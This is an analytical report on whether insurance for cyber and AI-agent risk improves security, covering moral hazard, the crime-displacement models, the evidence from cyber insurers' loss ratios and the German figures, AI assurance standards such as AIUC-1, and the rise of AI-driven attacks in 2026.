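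Conditions can also make firms overspend. If the control cost $25,000, it would cost more than it saved the firm and the insurer together, but an insurer that doesn't pay for the control might demand it anyway. That demand would be justified only if the control prevented more than $7,100 of losses at other firms. Persuading the firm with a discount instead would take about $12,100, which is more than the insurer expects to pay in claims, so the insurer would never offer it.

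If a policy requires a security control and the insurer finds out after a loss that the firm had switched it off, the insurer may refuse to pay. That gives other policyholders a reason to keep their controls on, but the victims may get nothing if the firm can't pay them itself.

### Trout's conditions

Trout asks when insurance reduces harm overall, after allowing for moral hazard. The answer depends first on how far firms are from taking the right amount of care without insurance. If they already took the right amount, insurers would have nothing to improve.

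Several things can make firms too careless. They may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or expect the government to rescue them. Managers who will hold their jobs for only a short time have little reason to prevent a disaster that might happen in thirty years. Founders may be overconfident, and a firm close to bankruptcy may worry more about this month's sales than a future lawsuit. Safety research may also help competitors as much as the firm that pays for it.

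Trout thinks insurers can help more when the victims are strangers than when they are customers, because customers can often punish a dangerous product by buying something else. Insurers can also help more when accidents are rare and very large, because firms tend to neglect such accidents.

Premiums can't correct all of these problems. If two AI companies are racing to release a product, a premium that exactly matches each company's risk leaves them with the same trade-off between speed and safety as before. To change that trade-off, insurers would have to do something else, such as pay for safety research or enforce a minimum standard. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes.

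How much insurers achieve then depends on four things.

| | More likely to reduce harm | Less likely to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | A large firm that can supply good data | Many small, varied customers |
| Risk | A large accident, with clear and strict liability | Crime, fast-changing technology, or harm that emerges decades later |
| Insurer | A mutual or a specialist | A compensation fund that charges everyone the same rate |
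| Market | One insurer or a few | Many insurers that benefit from each other's safety work |

The liability rule affects whether insurers have a reason to improve security, because an insurer can also cut its payments without making anything safer, for instance by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings out of the record. Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove negligence, so lawyers have less to dispute and preventing the accident becomes the better investment.

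The advantage of having only one insurer also depends on the law. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a firm with the rest of its industry. A single insurer may then prefer to keep the industry's standards low, because safety research that raised them would expose its other customers to more lawsuits.

The example insurer does poorly on most of these measures. It has 1,000 small customers, a risk that changes every few months, and rivals that could copy its safety advice. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, and the example insurer's limit is $1 million. It can offer standard discounts and set a few conditions, but it can't afford to send engineers to each customer.

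Trout's case is stronger for a specialist insurer that covers a few AI developers against catastrophes. But Trout doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, so the framework can't show whether the benefits would exceed the moral hazard in a particular market.

### Criminals do not pay the premium

A control that stops an agent from deleting a database by mistake reduces total losses, but one that stops a criminal may lead the criminal to attack another firm instead, as in the earlier example of 1,000 firms. An insurer that covers both firms then has no reason to offer a discount. If a different insurer covers the second firm, the first firm's insurer saves money and may offer a discount, even though the control only moves the crime elsewhere.

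Insurance could also increase total crime. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) models criminals who attack only while it is profitable. The number of attackers depends on what all firms together spend on security, but each firm ignores its own small effect. The model assumes that insurers audit security perfectly and charge exactly the expected loss, which are close to ideal conditions for encouraging care, yet in most cases insurance lowers security spending and attracts more attackers.

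This happens because uninsured firms in the model fear a large loss, so they spend more on security than would minimize their average costs. Full insurance removes this fear, and they cut their security spending to the level that minimizes average costs.

Massacci and colleagues illustrate this with identical firms that each have 100 units of wealth and lose 110 in a successful attack. Their formulas and parameters imply the following results.

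| | Security spending per firm | Attackers per firm | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No insurance | 32.9 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Fairly priced insurance | 29.2 | 0.52 | 26% |
| Fairly priced insurance, with security set by a regulator | 39.1 | 0.26 | 13% |

Introducing insurance cuts security spending by 11% and raises the number of successful attacks by 30%. Firms still prefer to be insured, because the insurer pays for their losses. The regulator requires more security than firms would choose because it counts the attacks that each firm's spending prevents elsewhere.

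Massacci and colleagues are also more pessimistic than Trout about having a single insurer. In their model, a monopolist may require less security than firms would choose without insurance, because more attacks make customers willing to pay higher premiums. Trout expects a monopolist to invest more in prevention because it keeps more of the savings. Who is right depends on whether extra danger raises the insurer's premiums by more than its claims.

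The result for fairly priced insurance depends on firms fearing losses enough to spend more on security than would minimize their average costs. If managers underestimate the danger, as Trout thinks many do, they start with too little security, and an insurer's price or conditions could push them to buy more. The model also assumes that criminals choose victims at random, which fits mass phishing better than an attack planned against one company.

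Victims may be more willing to pay a ransom if an insurer will cover it, a problem that this model leaves out. A criminal who demands a ransom gets only what the victim is willing to pay, whereas a thief who tricks an agent into sending $50,000 gets the same amount whether or not the victim is insured.

Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to mount and has a 5% chance of locking up a firm's data, in which case the criminals demand $1 million. If 30% of victims pay, the criminals expect to collect $15,000 per attack, less than it costs them, so they have no reason to try. If insurance raises that share to 60%, they expect $30,000, and the attack becomes profitable even though the firms' security hasn't changed.

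Trout compares this with kidnap insurance, which may make policyholders more attractive targets. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that banning such insurance reduced kidnapping. But in important markets where it is legal, insurers have worked hard to limit the problem, and some scholars think they could do so only because a few insurers dominate the business.

Cyber insurers can pay to restore a victim's data without covering the ransom. They can also discount premiums for firms with reliable backups, which make victims less willing to pay the ransom. In the example, the attack stops being profitable if fewer than 40% of victims pay.

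## The evidence that insurance changes security practice

In theory, insurers can make firms more secure by charging them less when they take more care. Cyber insurance is the closest thing to a test of this, because cyber insurers have offered discounts for good security and have sometimes refused firms that lacked it. They have clearly changed what firms have to say on application forms, but it is much harder to show that they have changed how often firms get hacked.

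### The price rise and the new requirements

Ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021, and insurers' claims rose faster than their premiums. In the last quarter of 2021, American firms paid on average 130% more for cyber insurance than a year earlier, according to the insurance broker Marsh. Many insurers also stopped covering firms without certain controls. The best known is multi-factor authentication (MFA), and others include software that detects intruders on individual computers and backups that an attacker can't reach.

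The timing suggests that insurers helped spread these controls, since a firm that could not renew its policy without MFA had a strong reason to install it. But the same attacks also frightened uninsured firms. In May 2021 the US government ordered its agencies to adopt MFA, and Google began turning on a second login step for users automatically. To isolate the insurers' effect, a researcher would have to compare similar firms that did and did not face the requirement, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

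Answers on application forms also overstate the change. Suppose a requirement raises the share of applicants who say they use MFA from 50% to 90%. If half of those who say yes have not set it up properly, as one adviser to insurers found, the share with properly configured MFA rises only from 25% to 45%.

High premiums make a discount for adopting a security control more persuasive. A 25% discount on a $10,000 premium is worth $2,500 a year. If the premium rises by 130%, the same discount is worth $5,750. If the premium then falls by a third, the discount is worth about $3,800, although the control costs as much as before.

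### What happened as prices fell

US cyber insurance prices fell for 13 quarters in a row before levelling off in 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*). S&P Global Ratings thinks they could rise in the second half of 2027.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers lose their influence over security when they compete on price. They think that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pushed for minimum requirements earlier, MFA would have spread sooner and made the ransomware surge less severe. Their argument is plausible, but there seem to be no published counts of how many insurers relaxed their requirements after 2022, or by how much.

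The regulators' figures for 2025 give only indirect evidence. Hinton (2026) reports in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* that the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, rose from 48.7% to 53%, the highest since the ransomware surge. Cheaper insurance explains that rise better than more frequent claims from lax security would. Premium per policy at American insurers fell by about 21%. Claims rose 20% while the number of policies rose 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%.

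This doesn't show that policyholders became more secure either. If many of the new policies went to small firms with little cover, claims per policy could fall without any firm changing its behaviour. The figures also predate the surge in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

A security requirement can also lose its value as attackers change their methods. Sanjose (2026) reports in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* that by November 2026, attackers' methods had moved beyond what insurers' renewal forms cover. An insurer that still requires last year's controls may look strict but miss the way ransomware now gets in.

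Cyber insurance prices have been slow to respond to the new attacks. In May, an Insurance Journal opinion piece, *The AI Boom* (2026), predicted higher premiums and stricter wording about the "reasonable precautions" firms must take. In September, Moody's found that premiums were still falling as AI attacks accelerated (Recamara, 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*). By December prices had stopped falling but had not clearly begun to rise, so insurers had not yet regained the bargaining power they had in 2021.

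### Which controls predict claims

Insurers can only improve security if they ask for controls that work. The economist Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined the policies, questionnaires and pricing formulas that American insurers had filed with state regulators, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019). Some insurers charged a flat rate, and others adjusted it mainly for a firm's revenue or assets. Only the more sophisticated formulas took account of the firm's security. Several insurers admitted to guessing, copying competitors' prices or borrowing rates from other kinds of insurance. (Romanosky is also one of Trout's co-authors.)

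That study covers the period before the price rise, and insurers have more data now. In 2023, Marsh's parent company matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later cyber incidents. Firms that had hardened their systems, for instance by switching off unneeded features, were five to six times less likely to have an incident. Firms that used MFA were only about 1.4 times less likely to have one, and the benefit depended on using it for every kind of remote and administrator access. If those figures are roughly right, MFA, the control insurers are best known for requiring, was one of the weaker predictors of whether a firm would have an incident.

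But a firm that hardens its systems probably does many other things well, so some of the benefit attributed to hardening may come from those other things. MFA may also seem less effective than it is because almost every firm claims to have it.

*Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian businesses, found even less. It used a statistical method that picks out the best predictors from a large set, and none of the individual security measures, including anti-malware software, network security and access controls, predicted whether a firm would have an incident. The measures may still help. A firm that has been attacked may buy more protection, and a firm with better monitoring notices more attacks, and both effects would hide the benefit.

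The same study found that firms with cyber insurance were 4.3 percentage points less likely to have an incident. This is the most direct evidence for insurance among these studies, but it is weak. The gap is significant only at the 10% level, meaning a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if insurance made no difference, and the researchers tested many possible predictors, which makes a chance result more likely. Insurers may also have turned away the least secure firms, which would produce the gap without improving anyone's security. The researchers call for studies that can establish causation.

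### Sorting insurers by their results

Trout and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that insurers reduce losses. The first is a ranking of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups by loss ratio. The best quarter of these groups consistently beat the market by more than 20%. The gap between the best and worst quarters was 53 percentage points in 2019 and grew to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues conclude that better selection of customers and better prevention led to fewer and smaller claims.

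Any ranking by results will have a best and a worst group, even if luck is the only difference between them. Suppose there were 20 copies of the example insurer, with equally secure customers and the same $14,430 premium. Each would have an expected loss ratio of 69%, but in a typical year luck would move the actual ratio up or down by about 28 points. The five luckiest insurers would average about 36% and the five unluckiest about 103%, a gap of 67 points.

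The insurers in the real ranking are much larger than the example insurer, so luck should matter less for them, although a few huge claims can still distort a year's result. Some of the gap between them probably reflects skill, but the ranking can't show how much, or whether the skill is in improving customers' security or in finding customers who were already secure. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by raising its prices.

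The wider gap in 2020 is not stronger evidence. If every insurer's claims had risen by 40% while prices stayed the same, a gap of 53 points would have grown to 74 points even if no insurer was better run than before.

A fairer test would rank insurers by their 2019 results and follow the same companies through 2020. If the leaders stayed ahead, luck would be an unlikely explanation. Trout and colleagues point instead to two specialists, Beazley and Corvus, that combine insurance with help preventing losses and report low loss ratios. Two successful companies aren't enough evidence, because other insurers may have offered similar help and done badly.

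### The German figures

The second piece of evidence comes from Germany. Trout and colleagues describe a survey of businesses in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. The figures match those in a press release from the insurer Allianz Commercial, *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025). Allianz attributes the 70% to "insurance industry figures" and compares it with the growth in the economic impact of cybercrime, so its comparison doesn't come from a survey that asked insured and uninsured firms the same questions.

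The two numbers may therefore measure different things. If the industry counts what insurers pay, deductibles and limits could explain the whole gap. Suppose a firm's loss rises by 250%, from $1 million to $3.5 million, and its policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $1.5 million limit. The insurer's payment rises from $900,000 to $1.5 million, an increase of 67%, although the firm's losses grew as fast as everyone else's.

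Insured firms may also differ from uninsured ones. Allianz notes that attackers have shifted towards smaller companies, which tend to have weaker defences. If large firms are more likely to buy insurance, insured losses would grow more slowly even if insurers had no influence on security. But if the number of insured firms grew over the four years, losses per insured firm rose by less than 70%, which would strengthen Allianz's case.

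Allianz attributes the gap to policyholders' greater awareness of risk, the precautions that insurers require, and the help insurers give before and after an attack. That help could well matter because, according to Allianz, a ransomware attack that gets as far as stealing and encrypting data can cost 1,000 times as much as one that the victim stops early. In the first half of 2025, the average size of Allianz's cyber claims fell by more than half and large claims became about 30% less frequent, while the total number of claims barely changed, as one would expect if firms were catching attacks sooner. Allianz attributes the improvement mainly to large companies' investment in security, but does not say how much they would have invested without insurance.

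### The sceptics' case

Many scholars of cyber insurance doubt that it has improved security much. Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argues in *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) that insurers have struggled to gather data showing which precautions reduce losses. Without such data, even an insurer that wants to reward good security may reward the wrong precautions.

Insurers may even make it harder to learn from breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed breach responders for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers, whom insurers often help to choose, commonly direct the investigation and discourage written reports that an opponent could use in court. The victim saves on legal costs, but neither the victim nor the insurer gets a full account of what went wrong.

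Legal scholars have made this argument about insurance in general. Trout summarizes their examples, which include insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout concedes that both sides of the debate have mostly collected examples of success or failure, which can't show how often insurance works.

Crime is a further difficulty because criminals respond to insurance. Tom Baker and Anja Shortland argue in *The Government Behind Insurance Governance* (2022) that insurers need governments' help to control crime. Insurers can't arrest a ransomware gang or stop another country from sheltering one.

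There is weaker evidence for the common belief that insurance makes victims pay ransoms. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023), a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay than uninsured ones. Insurance could still have raised ransoms in other ways, for example if criminals demand more from victims they know are insured.

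The best reply to the sceptics is that much of their evidence comes from a period when insurers required little of their customers. After 2020, insurers refused firms that lacked basic controls and still sold policies. But they did so only when claims were high and cover was scarce, which supports the sceptics' view that competition usually prevents insurers from being this strict.

Trout and colleagues also point to successes outside cyber insurance. Property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. In 1996 the laboratory introduced a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and in 1999 the American electrical code began to require the device. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Much else about homes changed over those years, and insurers no longer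 funded the laboratory. The case is better evidence that tested standards can save lives when builders have to follow them than that insurance premiums can save lives on their own.

### What AI insurers and standards require

Most policies that cover AI agents probably include no requirements specific to agents. Trout and colleagues cite a March 2026 estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents comes from older policies that don't mention AI. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering agents has no reason to set requirements for them.

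Insurers may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. In a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, whose respondents were mostly underwriters, nearly half believed that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different firms, and a system can be adequate without being mature, but the gap is large enough to be worrying.

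Specialist insurers ask for more. Insurers can rely on an outside standard instead of each inventing their own requirements. Trout and colleagues compare four such standards.

| Standard | Issued by | What it asks for | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Sound management processes, and tests with no set pass mark | Probably every five years |
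| AI Risk Management Framework | US government's standards institute | Voluntary steps, with no certification | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Detailed security controls, and tests with no set pass mark | Not stated |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Detailed controls, and minimum scores in quarterly tests | Every quarter |

The differences are clearest for a specific failure such as hallucination. AIUC-1 calls for filters that check an agent's answers against source material and for citations that users can see, and an agent has to pass an outside test to be certified. The American framework lists hallucination as a risk and recommends safeguards. ISO 42001 does not mention it and only requires organizations to define and document how they check their systems, so a firm could hold an ISO certificate even if its agent regularly invented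 refund policies.

AIUC-1 looks the most useful of the four for an insurer, because it sets pass marks and changes quickly. But the comparison comes from Trout's paper, and Trout works for the company that owns AIUC-1. The paper discloses this conflict and says that three of its authors work for the company, although its author list gives that affiliation for four. It also lists the standard's drawbacks, such as the burden on firms and the frequent changes.

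The company also sells insurance. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that, by the company's own account, it tests agents against the standard and offers better terms to safer ones. Selling both certification and insurance could encourage honesty, since the company may have to pay for the damage if it certifies a dangerous agent. But it also earns money by certifying and insuring more agents, so how well this works depends on how much of each claim the company itself pays.

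### How insurers check

Cyber insurers already check some controls with automated scans that examine a firm's systems from outside and take minutes. These scans can detect an unpatched web server, but not whether an agent needs approval before it pays an invoice.

Audits can look inside the firm, but they go out of date. Trout and colleagues therefore propose combining a yearly audit with quarterly tests. They hope model providers will later supply much of the evidence directly, such as which model version a customer uses, whether its content filter is on, and how often its agents make payments or run code. A record of each agent's actions could also show whether people review the actions they are supposed to approve. This data would be far better than a questionnaire, but providers and their customers would have to agree to share it.

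Some start-ups promise to do this much faster. Klaimee advertises risk evaluation, certification and liability insurance for agents, all within 24 hours. That may be enough time to run automated tests, but not to observe how an agent behaves over months of real work.

Harbor plans to monitor its customers' agents and block bad actions, according to Insurance Business. Because Harbor would operate this control itself, it would not need to check whether customers had put it in place. So far there is only the company's own claim, with no published results.

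If Harbor does publish results, the number of blocked actions will be a poor measure of the losses it prevents. The example insurer's customers have 10,000 attempted destructive actions a year but only 12 or 13 claims, so a monitor that blocked every attempt could prevent at most those 12 or 13. Having every customer rely on the same monitor would also add a risk that they all fail at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

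### Measuring whether requirements work

Nobody appears to have published evidence that agents certified under any of these standards cause fewer losses than others. Simply comparing the two groups would not show whether certification reduces losses, because careful firms are more likely to seek certification.

An insurer could test whether discounts change security practice by running an experiment. At renewal, it could offer a random half of its customers a discount for installing a particular control, then check a few months later how many in each half had installed it. If the discount raised adoption from 40% to 60%, about 200 firms would give a good chance of detecting the difference. The example insurer could do this in one renewal season.

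Showing that the control reduces claims would take far longer. If the control halved the frequency of claims from 1.25% to 0.63% a year, the insurer would need about 7,500 firm-years of data to have the same chance of detecting the reduction, which would take seven to eight years to collect from all its customers. It therefore makes more sense to measure adoption directly and use technical tests to check whether the control works.

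### What good practice would prevent

The case for spreading basic controls became stronger in autumn 2026. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency said best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The attackers' agents work faster and more thoroughly than people, and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

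The statement covers only the attacks that the agency knows about, and undetected attacks may be harder to prevent. It describes the current tools as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be stealthier. Firms have known about most of these precautions for years without taking them, so more advice alone may not help much. Insurers might help by giving firms a financial reason to follow the advice.

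Premiums are most likely to increase the use of controls that are cheap and easy to check. The table applies this to five controls and gives an example of what each would not protect against.

| Control | How an insurer could check it | A loss it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Installing security updates quickly | Scan the firm's systems from outside | An attack on a flaw that has no fix yet |
| MFA on every remote login | Inspect the login settings | An agent misusing access it already has |
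| Removing unused keys | Compare the list of keys with logs of their use | Theft of a key that is in use |
| Narrow permissions for each agent | Read the agent's configuration | A costly mistake within those permissions |
| Backups that agents can't delete | Watch the firm restore its data | A payment to a thief |

Narrow permissions may be the most valuable of these for agents, because they limit both accidents and attacks. Britain and its closest intelligence partners warn in joint guidance against giving agents overly broad access to systems, data and tools, and note that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Removing a permission may take a firm only a few hours of work, compared with $15,000 a year for a monitoring system, so even a modest discount could pay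 for that work.

Firms will find it harder to keep up with security updates. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. At that pace, an annual form on whether a firm installs updates promptly is of little use, but a weekly scan could at least find the firms that have fallen behind.

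Insurance also reaches only the firms that buy it. Small businesses have been slow to do so, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026). Yet in Verizon figures cited by Allianz, ransomware played a part in 88% of data breaches at small and medium-sized firms, compared with 39% at large ones. Suppose that 30% of firms have insurance, that insurers' conditions raise the share of insured firms with good security by 20 percentage points, and that good security stops 90% of attacks. Successful attacks across the economy would then fall by only about 5%, or by less if criminals moved on to other victims.

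A widespread attack can also overwhelm the specialists whom many cyber policies provide to contain breaches and restore data. Satter (2026) reports in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* that when a client in Asia was breached on October 29, an executive at Sygnia, an Israeli company that does this work, realized the company had reached its limit. When hundreds of policyholders need the same few experts in the same week, even a firm with good backups may take longer to recover, and its losses grow in the meantime.
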